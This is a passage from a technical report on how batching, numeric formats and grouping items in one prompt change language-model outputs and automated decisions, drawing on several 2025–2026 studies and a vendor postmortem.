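| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36–0.59% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32–0.51% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67–1.27% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47–0.84% | 95.8% | 100% |
| DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.02–1.16% | 69.7% | 77.1% |

In the first four models, nearly every flip swapped the two leading tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, stable steps had an average of 1.07 tokens within 0.25 of the highest logit, counting the top token, while steps that flipped had 2.13. Most of these tests filled the batch with copies of one prompt, but mixing different prompts made little difference (0.53% of steps flipped, against 0.48%).

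Replies seem to diverge at a single step, without a gradual drift in the cached keys and values beforehand. Chu and colleagues found that these differed slightly from the reference before the first flip, but the difference didn't grow from token to token. At the flip, it jumped by a factor of 41 for keys and 44 for values in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

The exception is DSR1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In about 10% of its flips, the reference token wasn't among the batched run's top 50. Chu and colleagues say near-ties are more common in this model. That would explain why it has more flips, but not how a token can fall from first place to below fiftieth. Some logits must have moved much further than usual. The calibration could have missed this because it covered only the 50 highest logits.

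The calibration also shows that a safe value for *e* is hard to find. Twice the largest change recorded for this model was 7.75. But MarginGate, which rechecks steps with small margins, had to recheck every step with a margin below 16 before all the replies matched the reference. At 8, the next lower threshold tested, it missed some flips. For Llama-3.1-8B, twice the largest change was 1.81 and the threshold needed was 4. The margin condition still holds, but *e* must be at least as large as the change at any step, and the largest change in a sample may be too low.

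### Flips by margin

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, sorted the steps by margin. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, in float16, a 16-bit format with a finer grid than bfloat16. They ran each passage alone, then alone again as a control, and then in a batch of 32. The control produced no flips, so any flip in the third run came from batching.

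Of 32,640 steps, 62 flipped (0.19%). All 62 were among the 1,405 steps (4.3%) with margins below 0.05, and 4.4% of the steps in that group flipped. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured changes in the margin, which combine the movements of both logits. The largest change was 0.086.

They also report 45 flips for what looks like the same test, with the same model, format, batch sizes and number of steps. They don't explain the discrepancy, but the most likely cause is the GPU. The run with 45 flips used an L4, and some earlier runs used an older chip, the T4. The typical change in margin was almost identical on the two chips, but the largest was 0.0859 on one and 0.1328 on the other. The 0.1328 appears to come from the L4, because the typical change listed with it matches the L4 run. The run with 62 flips had a largest change of 0.086, so it probably used the T4. If so, switching chips changed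 the number of flips by about a third, with the same weights and text.

### Number format and batch shape

The number format has a strong effect on the flip rate. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated the test on the L4 in three formats:

| Format | Smallest change in margin | 99.9% of changes were no larger than | Flips in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.0078125 | 0.046875 | 45 |
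| bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |

The smallest nonzero change is one grid step. Float16 stores three more binary digits than bfloat16, so its steps should be 2³ = 8 times finer, and the measured ratio was 8.00. The 32-bit format stores 13 more digits than float16, and the measured ratio was 8,192, or 2¹³. In both 16-bit formats, 99.9% of the changes were at most six steps, and about half were zero because the error was too small to reach the next step.

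A six-step change in bfloat16 is 0.375, six times the 0.0625 margin between APPROVE and REFER. In float16 it is 0.047, which is less than the margin, so the leading answer would usually stay the same. These sizes come from a very small model, and a larger one may have different limits.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) also found that the number format matters when models generate text. Changing the batch size flipped the first token for 2.1% of inputs in bfloat16 and 0.4% in float16. In 32-bit arithmetic, no token changed for any of the 5,610 inputs per model.

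The exact shape of the batch can make the effect vanish by accident. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often batching changed the margin at all, using a version of the same small model in bfloat16:

| Length of each sequence | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 53.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 288 tokens | 56.2% | 55.9% | 55.2% |
| 320 tokens | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0% |
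| 384 tokens | 53.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 512 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A test using only 512-token sequences would miss the problem in this model. The total number of tokens doesn't explain the pattern, because 16 sequences of 384 tokens (6,144 in all) still showed changes, while 8 sequences of 512 (4,096) didn't. The pattern probably arises because the kernels use the same reduction order for some shapes. In another test, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave the same number of flips and the same sizes of change, which also suggests that the kernels use only a few orders.

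Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty warn against using these shapes as a remedy because the shapes depend on one model, one kernel library and one type of chip. On Apple's chips, the same operations gave identical results at the shapes the two researchers tried. A flip rate therefore means little without the sequence length, batch size and hardware.

### What one flip does to the rest of the reply

Suppose the benefits model has written "The household's income is", and the words "below" and "close" have nearly equal probabilities of coming next. If it picks "below", it might go on to say that the income is below the limit, and end with APPROVE. If it picks "close", it might write that the income is close to the limit and that someone should check it, and end with REFER. Rounding decides only that one word, but the model then continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer can differ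 as much as any two texts can.

Chu and colleagues tested whether individual flips account for the whole divergence. At each flip, they restored the reference token and its cached keys and values, and changed nothing else in the run. Every reply from all four models then matched the reference in full. The average number of repairs per reply ranged from 0.93 to 2.35 across the models.

In the test by Du and colleagues, TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, answered 100 school mathematics problems in both bfloat16 and float16. The replies differed on 59 of them. In 30 of these, the two leading tokens were exactly tied in bfloat16 at the step where the replies first differed. In 24, the replies had different lengths, and one pair differed by 236 tokens even though replies were limited to 256.

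Even a low flip rate adds up over a long reply. On one of the mathematics sets, 0.48% of Llama-3.1-8B's steps flipped. If every step had this chance, independently of the others, the probability of at least one flip in *n* steps would be 1 − 0.9952ⁿ:

| Length of reply | Chance of at least one flip |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.5% |
| 150 tokens (the benefits reply) | 51% |
| 200 tokens | 62% |
| 1,000 tokens | 99% |

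But the steps aren't independent. Margins depend on the text, so near-ties cluster where more than one wording is plausible and are rare in the middle of a set phrase. The number of near-ties therefore varies widely by prompt. Outputs for prompts with many near-ties tend to diverge early, so those that still match after 100 tokens are on average less likely to diverge later. A second run with exactly the same sequence of batches would flip at the same places, so flips aren't random draws either.

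*Same Probe, Different Numbers* gives an example of this error. If the 2.1% risk at the first token had applied to each of the first 20, about 35% of the replies would have diverged by then, but only 25% did. In other cases the formula works well. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a small model on mathematics problems, 197 of about 30,000 steps flipped, and the average reply was 119 tokens long. The formula predicts that 54% of replies would diverge, and 53.8% did. The formula is good enough for a rough estimate, but it can't give the risk for a particular application.

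### From a changed text to a changed decision

A token flip counts as a decision flip only if it changes the final verdict, and many flips don't. In the tests by Du and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in both formats for only 26.2% of programming problems, but the two versions had the same test result on 97.6% of all the problems.

TinyLlama's answers were less stable. It gave identical replies to 41 of the 100 mathematics problems and the same final answer to 58, so the answer changed in 42 of the 59 cases where the text did. The model is a poor guide, though, because it solved only about 2% of such problems in a related test, and most of its answers must have been close to guesses.

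*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a related experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers suppressed one apparently unimportant word in each mathematics problem and compared the new reply with the original. The reasoning changed substantially in 29.4% of cases and the final answer in 23.0%. Nearly half of the replies first differed from the original at a number, a name or a logical word. The word stayed suppressed throughout the new reply, which is a bigger disturbance than a single flip, yet most final answers stayed the same.

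The office could ask for the verdict without reasons, leaving only one step that could flip. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, studied a similar case, text classifiers that produce a label in a single pass. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch shape changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In bfloat16 some labels changed, mostly where the top two classes were close, and one prediction's probabilities shifted by 56.7 percentage points. The paper also proves a version of the margin condition for probabilities, under which the label can't change if the gap between the top two probabilities is more than twice the total variation. Most of the classifiers were trained from scratch, so these rates may not apply to a large language model that gives a one-word verdict.

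Leaving out the reasons can also change the verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied models that judged which of two responses was better. In up to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge, the model opened with the letter for one response and then reasoned its way to the other. An office that read only the first token would get a different decision in those cases, even if the server's arithmetic were repeatable.

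When a model writes its reasons before its verdict, the verdict is often settled before the model reaches it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) makes this point about judges that reason first, whose verdict token copies a conclusion already in the text. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise reports that judges' scores are often more concentrated on one value after written reasoning. APPROVE might lead REFER by ten logits at the last step only because the model chose "below" over "close" by a margin of one grid step a hundred tokens earlier. An auditor who looked only at the verdict's margin would wrongly conclude that rounding could not have changed the decision.

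Reasoning also creates more points where a rounding difference can change the answer. Du and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length had near-ties 1.7 times as often as comparable models without that training, and their rate of identical replies was 10 to 15 percentage points lower.

### A small margin is not the same as doubt

A small margin sometimes reflects uncertainty about the case, as when APPROVE and REFER are nearly tied and the applicant's income is right at the limit. It can also reflect a choice between wordings, such as "so" and "therefore", that has nothing to do with the applicant.

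The margin at the verdict can be just as misleading. In one test for *Cherry-pick Override*, the judge had to answer with a single letter. After the chosen letter, the most likely tokens were punctuation marks and word fragments, while each of the other verdict letters had a probability below one in ten billion. The margin therefore measured how close the model came to formatting its answer differently, not how close it came to a different verdict.

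A wide margin doesn't make a decision correct. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to have wider margins, fewer of its tokens flipped, but it solved slightly fewer math problems.

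## How often the serving batch changes answers and decisions

Researchers measure the effect of batching on whole answers by how often the text changes, how often the decision changes, or how much the overall share of each decision changes. These measures can give very different results. Suppose the benefits office runs the same 1,000 applications twice under different traffic, and 500 replies differ in wording. In five of those, the decision also changes, three times from APPROVE to REFER and twice from REFER to APPROVE. The text changes in 50% of cases and the decision in 0.5%, but the share of approvals falls by only 0.1 percentage points. A published figure for "variation" may refer to any of the three.

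### A thousand replies to one prompt

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply. After Feynman's date of birth, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

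That first split explains little of the variety. The eight replies can make at most eight versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later. Still, 80 versions is far fewer than 1,000, as one would expect if the kernels use only a few reduction orders and the text can change only at near-ties.

As a control, Thinking Machines repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, and all 1,000 replies were identical. Batch dependence therefore accounts for all the variation in this test. The test doesn't measure how often decisions change, because it used one open-ended prompt that didn't call for a decision. Queens is part of New York City, so neither version was wrong at the point where the replies first diverged.

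### Scores on long reasoning problems

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, one for each combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The two models that write long chains of reasoning could use up to 32,768 tokens per problem, and the other two could use up to 2,048.

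The most widely quoted results are that accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Both come from bfloat16 runs on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and the accuracy figure is for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both are standard deviations, which measure the typical distance from the average, not the gap between the highest and lowest values. The model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. For length, Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the 12 answers to each problem and then averaged over the problems, which gave about 9,190 tokens for this model.

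These figures are not ranges, though they are easily mistaken for them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), for example, repeats that accuracy "varies by up to 9%", but the actual range was wider. On the A100 set-ups alone, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems (37% to 53%).

The 12 set-ups also mix the effect of batch size with the effect of hardware. The results for individual A100 set-ups make it possible to separate them:

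| Hardware | Solved with a batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two A100s | 14 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Four A100s | 13 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

Only the batch size changes along each row. In both rows, the best and worst scores differ by three problems, so at least three of the 30 answers changed between right and wrong. The number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the score.

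The L40S results were less even. With two of these GPUs, the standard deviation across the three batch sizes was 3.33 points, so the best and worst scores were two problems apart out of 30. With four GPUs, it was 13.47 points, and the gap must have been seven or eight problems. In that case, changing only the batch size switched at least 23% of the answers between right and wrong.

When Yuan and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and changed the GPUs, the standard deviation was between 7.2 and 12.6 points. Each of these comparisons used only three or four runs, too few to tell whether batch size or hardware matters more. Yuan and colleagues also found no clear trend in accuracy. In 32-bit arithmetic, the model's AIME'24 accuracy was the same in all 12 set-ups, as we would expect if rounding caused the variation.

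The same model's accuracy varied less on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of 1.04 percentage points over the 12 set-ups. On four A100s, it solved 427 problems with a batch size of 8, 443 with 16 and 435 with 32. At least 16 answers (3.2%) therefore changed from wrong to right when the batch size grew from 8 to 16.

The text changed far more often than the score. For 99.6% of the MATH500 problems, this model's 12 answers weren't all identical. For the two models without long reasoning, the figures were 77.6% and 90.2%. These percentages are higher than the chance that any two runs differ, because a problem counts as changed if even one of the 12 answers is different. They also include the effects of hardware differences. In 32-bit arithmetic, the answers differed on 1.8% to 9.2% of problems, depending on the model.

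The two models without long reasoning had steadier scores on AIME'24. When only the batch size changed, each model's best and worst scores differed by at most two problems. But their accuracy on these problems was only about 11% and 4% in Yuan and colleagues' tests with random sampling, so they had few correct answers that a change in batch size could turn wrong.

Averaging over many answers makes a benchmark score more stable, but it doesn't help an applicant, who gets only one decision. When Yuan and colleagues averaged the results of 64 random answers to each AIME'24 problem, the reasoning model's score had a standard deviation of 0.37 points across the six A100 set-ups, compared with 5.44 points for single greedy answers.

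### Refusals and harmful requests

A model that receives a harmful request must refuse or comply, which is closer to the choice between APPROVE and REFER. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four linked studies of whether batching changes the choice to refuse or comply.

The first study tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and produced 31,410 scored rows, each for one prompt run under two or more conditions. The conditions included batch sizes from 1 to 32, all with greedy decoding. Some prompts tested safety, for example by asking for harmful instructions, while ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions served as a control. Software labelled the replies. The label changed in 0.51% of cases for safety prompts and 0.14% for the control.

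Most of the label changes were scoring errors, so these numbers alone don't show that batching disturbs refusals over three times as often as ordinary answers. A reviewer read 63 of the rows that the scoring software had flagged and found that the model's behaviour had changed in only 17. In the other 46, the software had made a mistake, such as treating a reworded refusal as something else. Kadadekar's corrected estimate is that about 0.16% of decisions changed.

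That estimate is rough. Only one person reviewed the rows, so we don't know how often a second reader would have disagreed, and reclassifying five rows would change the rate by almost a third. The reviewer also saw only candidates that the software had flagged, so the count leaves out any real change the software missed. The rate also depends on the denominator, since 17 flips are 0.16% of about 10,600 rows but 0.05% of the study's 31,410.

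Kadadekar then extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records. In the larger test, labels changed about as often for safety prompts as for control questions (a ratio of 0.94), so safety prompts no longer appeared more susceptible. Across models, between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, and the type of safety training a model had received didn't predict its rate.

The rate at which batching changed a model's text at all was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.909 with the rate of safety flips. The two rates may both depend on how many near-ties a model has, which would explain the correlation. But software labelled the replies in this study too. If it mistook some rewordings for changed decisions, as happened in the first study, models that reword their answers more would also seem to flip more, so scoring errors may account for part of the correlation.

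The third study kept the batch size at 8 and varied the other requests sent at the same time. Over 14,250 records, Kadadekar found no overall effect of batch composition. The test couldn't rule out a small effect, because the smallest it could reliably detect was 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected flip rate from the first study.

It is also unclear how often the intended requests shared a batch. A server may not process requests together even when they are sent together, and Kadadekar could confirm that it had done so in only 22.1% of cases. If the requests shared a batch in none of the other cases, a real effect of about 21 points would have shown up as only 4.7 in the results. The finding is compatible with the argument that other users' words don't affect a dense model's numbers, but it adds little support.

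The changes had no consistent direction across the two studies. In the 15-model study, 159 replies changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. In the composition study, 28 of 31 changes were towards the unsafe answer. A service that measured only one model under one set of conditions could easily draw the wrong general conclusion.

### What happened with batch-invariant kernels

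Kadadekar's fourth study tested whether ordinary batch-dependent kernels had caused the label changes. It reran 55 rows whose labels had changed in the first study, once with standard vLLM and once with its batch-invariant mode, both on an H100. The models, prompts and method of sending requests stayed the same.

| Mode | Rows | Labels that flipped | Texts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vLLM | 55 | 22 | 25 |
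| Batch-invariant vLLM | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The fall from 25 changed texts to none is the more convincing result, because comparing two texts requires no judgement about what counts as a refusal. Some of the 22 label flips may be scoring mistakes like those in the first study.

Kadadekar chose these 55 rows because their labels had already changed once, so the 22 flips don't mean that batching changes 40% of refusals. The other 33 rows didn't flip in the standard mode this time, and seven of the 22 that did went in a different direction from before. The test is good evidence about the cause of these flips, but it covered only three small models on one version of vLLM and one type of GPU, and it can't show how often flips occur elsewhere.

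### One-word decisions in a bias audit

The largest count of changed decisions comes from *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), an audit of demographic bias in models that pick from a list of options without giving reasons. Companies use such models for tasks like routing support tickets and moderating content, often with no person checking the result. The main test was BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Many leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct choice is an option such as "Can't answer".

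Mozo Quesada and colleagues reran ten of the model configurations to find out how much of their results was noise. Their software used a seed to shuffle the questions, then cut the list into consecutive batches. A new seed therefore placed each question in a batch with different questions, without changing its text.

About 6,200 of 1.19 million matched decisions (0.52%) changed between two runs with different seeds. When asked which parents were attentive, the model Qwen3.5-0.8B chose the low-income parents under one seed and the affluent parents under two others.

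Models varied widely around this average. Qwen3.5-0.8B changed up to 4.2% of its choices, while the other configurations changed between 0% and 1.6%. Two of the ten configurations processed questions one at a time, so they had no shared batch to change, and including them lowers the average. In a separate run that kept the original seed but set every batch size to 16, 0.52% of decisions changed again.

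Seven of the configurations reported a confidence score with each answer. Between the two seeds, none of their 454,372 decisions with a confidence of at least 0.7 changed. Below that level, 1.22% of Nimble-9B's decisions and 0.22% of Clef's changed, and none changed for the other five. This fits the evidence that flips occur at near-ties, but a confidence threshold isn't a proven safeguard. These results exclude Qwen3.5-0.8B, the least stable model, because it reported no confidence scores.

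Reordering the answer options had a much bigger effect. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues swapped the first two options, between 0% and 72.6% of answers changed, depending on the model and question category. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the range was 38% to 73%. Unlike a new seed, swapping the options changes the prompt.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that operators can choose the batch size for speed alone. That is reasonable for measuring bias, because bias scores showed no statistically significant differences between the repeated runs. But individual answers still changed, so the conclusion is less reassuring for an automated decision about a person.

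Random sampling can change decisions more often than this. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, who gave a clinical agent the same prompt twice with its default sampling settings. The agent chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs, with a range of 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. The tasks differ from those in the BBQ audit, so the comparison is only approximate. In both cases, if changing a patient's race alters fewer decisions than running the same prompt again, the auditor can't attribute those changes to race.

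### Financial tasks and model size

Another study, *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), appears to show that large models are much less repeatable than small ones. Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about company filings, writing client summaries and turning questions into database queries. At temperature zero, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters produced identical text in all 16 runs of each task. GPT-OSS-120B, with 120 billion parameters, had a consistency of 12.5%, or two runs in 16. They recommend the small models for regulated work and argue that this inconsistency comes with the larger architecture.

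Khatchadourian and Franco's experiment can't support a conclusion about batching, because they varied how many requests they sent at once (1, 4 or 16) but didn't control or record how the servers grouped them. One of the small models ran on a local machine. The other four models ran on IBM's cloud service, where batches could have included other customers' requests. The second small model stayed fully consistent on that service, so shared hosting alone doesn't explain the difference in consistency, but hardware and traffic may have differed between models.

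Even the local test may have involved little batching. When the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 16, the average response time for questions about company filings rose from 2.8 to 14.4 seconds, which suggests that at least some requests waited in a queue instead of sharing a batch. The number of runs is also unclear. Five models, three tasks and two temperatures, with 16 runs of each combination, make the stated total of 480, but testing every combination at three levels of simultaneous requests would take 1,440.

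The 12.5% figure also measures exact text, so a single extra comma counts as a change, and the other 87.5% of runs may have contained the same financial decision. Size alone can't make a model unrepeatable, because Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical replies from a model almost twice as large once the kernels were batch-invariant.

Output length may be part of the explanation. In the bias audit, gpt-oss-20B, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-OSS-120B, wrote a median of 209 tokens per choice, while most of the other models wrote a few tokens at most. If GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before it answers, its text can change at many more points.

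### A production fault at some batch sizes

A batch can affect an answer through software bugs as well as rounding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's replies in August and September 2025. One was a bug in how the software selected tokens, and it appeared only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations.

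Claude normally picks each token at random from the most likely candidates. On servers with TPUs, Anthropic found those candidates with an operation called approximate top-k, which saves time by allowing some mistakes among the least likely tokens. Those mistakes should rarely matter.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that these servers occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

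The workaround had been hiding a second problem, a bug in the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes made approximate top-k return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most likely token.

Unlike a rounding difference, this bug could remove the leading token even if it was far ahead. For example, if APPROVE led REFER by ten logits, a bug like this could still produce REFER.

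The bug was also hard to reproduce, because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that matched the fault. The engineers couldn't reproduce the bug on Claude Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact version of top-k, which is slightly less efficient.

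Anthropic gives no figure for how many requests this token bug affected, so its frequency can't be compared with the flip rates in the experiments. The postmortem reports that a separate fault, which sent requests to the wrong servers, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

Anthropic's usual tests didn't catch the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It needs further text to do this, which a one-word verdict doesn't allow.

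### Why the rates differ

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. They measured different things, and the answers varied greatly in length. This table includes only comparisons in which the batch changed but the hardware didn't:

| Type of output | How often the result changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One option from a list | 0% to 4.2% of choices, depending on the model | Mozo Quesada and colleagues |
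| Refusal or compliance, as labelled by software | 0% to 2.39%, depending on the model | Kadadekar |
| Long reasoning on 500 mathematics problems | At least 3.2% on four A100s | Yuan and colleagues |
| Long reasoning on 30 competition problems | At least 7% to 23%, depending on the GPUs | Yuan and colleagues |

The last two rows give minimum rates of change between the batch sizes with the best and worst scores, because Yuan and colleagues' accuracy figures show only the net change. These minimums are still mostly higher than the rates for short outputs. Long answers contain more near-ties, but length can't be the only factor, because the models and the difficulty of the problems also differ. A small change in reasoning is more likely to change the answer to a hard problem.

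How often a study finds changes also depends on how many runs it compares, because two runs show only the cases that happen to differ between those two. Yuan and colleagues compared twelve runs, which helps explain why almost every mathematics problem in their tests had at least one changed text.

### What the rates mean for a million decisions

Suppose a benefits system makes a million decisions a year. If different traffic would change 0.16% of them, 1,600 decisions would be affected, and at 0.5%, 5,000 would be. Neither rate comes from a benefits system, and the real figure could be higher or lower, especially if the model writes long reasons before deciding.

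The risk would vary between applicants. Suppose all 5,000 changes came from the 50,000 applications where the model was closest to undecided. Then 10% of those decisions would change and none of the other 950,000 would, so the 0.5% average would be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

A changed decision may still be correct. If the two runs disagree and the rules allow only one result, one of the runs must be wrong, but it could be either. The office normally runs each application only once, so it can't tell which 5,000 people would have received a different answer.

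## When several items are judged in one prompt

Grouping several items in one prompt can change decisions far more often than sharing a serving batch does. In the most detailed experiment on the practice, Xie and Alanwar put the same items into different groups, which changed 11% to 22% of decisions on two of the three tasks. Numerical noise from serving changed at most 2.1% of decisions.

### What a batched prompt saves

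Suppose 900 of the 1,200 tokens in the benefits prompt are instructions and eligibility rules, and the other 300 are the applicant's file. With one application per prompt, the office pays for 1,200 input tokens per applicant. With 25 applications per prompt, it pays for 900/25 + 300 = 336, which is 72% fewer.

*Batch Prompting* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that groups of three or four often worked well and that performance fell as the groups grew. It suggests that the model's earlier answers, some of them wrong, may lead to errors in the later ones.

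Some users now put many items and several questions in one prompt. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that has to label 100,000 texts on four questions. Asking one question about one text per prompt takes 400,000 requests. Putting 25 texts and all four questions in each prompt takes 4,000, and cuts the estimated cost with a mid-priced model from about $337 to under $50.

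### Why one verdict can depend on the others

In a typical batched prompt, the instructions come first, then the 25 files under the labels c0 to c24, then the request for a verdict on each. The model replies with a list of labels and verdicts, which it writes from left to right. If *x* stands for all the texts and *y*ₜ for the verdict in slot *t*, the probability of the whole list is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₀ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₁ | *x*, *y*₀) × … × *p*(*y*₂₄ | *x*, *y*₀, …, *y*₂₃).

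Every factor is conditioned on all 25 texts, and each one after the first is also conditioned on the earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar call these two routes of influence the text channel and the verdict channel. The prompt for one of their tasks told the model to keep the items apart, with the line "Each answer is graded on its own", but the verdicts still depended on the group.

This effect comes from a difference in the model's input, not from rounding, so even a chip with perfect arithmetic would compute different logits. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent it, since they only guarantee the same result for the same prompt. With such kernels, the office could reproduce a verdict exactly if it had kept all 25 files in their original order, but the applicant might still have received a different verdict alongside different files.

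### Separability and the flip rate

Xie and Alanwar define an item's context as its slot in the prompt, the other items in the prompt, and the order of those other items. A grader is separable if it gives each item the same verdict in every possible context. Its decisions are separable if each item's verdict, once reduced to yes or no, is the same in every possible context.

Let *p* be the share of all possible contexts in which an application gets APPROVE. If the office sorts its applications into random groups twice, the application can get APPROVE and then REFER, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or REFER and then APPROVE, with the same probability. The chance of a decision flip is therefore

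2*p*(1 − *p*).

An application that gets APPROVE in 90% of contexts has a flip chance of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The chance peaks at 50% when *p* = 0.5 and is zero when *p* is 0 or 1. The flip rate for the caseload is the average of these chances over all applications. If 700 of 1,000 applications always get the same decision and the other 300 get APPROVE in 80% of contexts, the expected flip rate is 0.3 × 32% = 9.6%. Without numerical noise, the expected flip rate is zero only if the decisions are separable.

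### Regrouping 2,000 items

Xie and Alanwar tested five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks of 2,000 items each. The models rated how harmful social-media comments were, graded short science answers against a reference answer, and predicted star ratings from review text. A cut-off turned each rating into a decision. A comment counted as harmful if it was rated at or above the level for insults or harassment, an answer had to be rated fully correct, and a review needed a predicted rating of at least four stars.

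Each model judged every item alone and in groups, using three random partitions of the 2,000 items into 80 prompts of 25. All runs used greedy decoding. Some decisions change after almost any edit to a prompt, so Xie and Alanwar also measured three baselines in which the groups stayed the same. In the first, they renamed the labels from c0 to m0 and so on. In the second, they reworded the instruction. In the third, they measured numerical noise by generating the replies to the same prompts one at a time instead of in a serving batch.

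| Task | Changed by a new random partition | Changed by renamed labels or a reworded instruction, whichever was larger | Changed by numerical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% | 0.9–2.1% |
| Short answers | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Star ratings | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% | 0.1–0.4% |

Across the five models, regrouping changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more decisions than the largest baseline on the first two tasks. On star ratings the difference was at most 2 points, below the threshold Xie and Alanwar had set before the experiment, so they claim the effect only for genuinely ambiguous judgements. The number of stars still changed for 16% to 21% of reviews, depending on the model, but mostly between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cut-off.

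Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, also did the first two tasks. Regrouping changed 5.9% to 14.6% of their decisions, 4.2 to 9.1 points above the largest baseline. These models were less affected on average than the smaller ones, but four models are too few to establish a trend with size.

Using smaller groups didn't help much. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of the main models' decisions on harm and grading differed from those they made when judging each item alone. With 50 items, the range was 12% to 23%.

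### Why accuracy hardly moves

A company that validated such a system on labelled examples would probably approve it. Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Judging items in batches instead of one at a time changed the five main models' AUROC on harm and grading by between −0.033 and +0.010.

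For yes-or-no decisions, simple arithmetic explains how accuracy can stay level while many decisions change. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the shares of wrong decisions in two runs, and *e*₁₂ the share that both runs get wrong. The flip rate is then

*e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*e*₁₂.

Suppose a model gets 150 of 1,000 items wrong when it judges them one at a time and 160 wrong when it judges them in batches, and that 100 of these errors are the same. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, but 110 decisions change, because batching corrects 50 errors and introduces 60 new ones. Two runs that each get 30% of the items wrong could disagree on anywhere from none to 60% of the items.

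AUROC also does not reflect changes in how often a model flags comments. Gemma-4, one of the main models, flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches, yet its AUROC rose slightly. In an earlier test on 2,000 comments from the same collection, it flagged 58% of the comments about race when it judged them one at a time and 35% in batches. GLM-4's rate rose instead, from 49% one at a time to 55% in batches.

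### Order, slot and membership

A new partition changes an item's neighbours, their order and the item's own slot all at once. Xie and Alanwar separated these influences by also running conditions that changed only some of them. For Qwen3-8B on harmful comments, the results were:

| What the researchers did | What changed for the item | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its slot and reordered the others | Order | 9.3% |
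| Reordered the whole batch | Order and slot | 12.8% |
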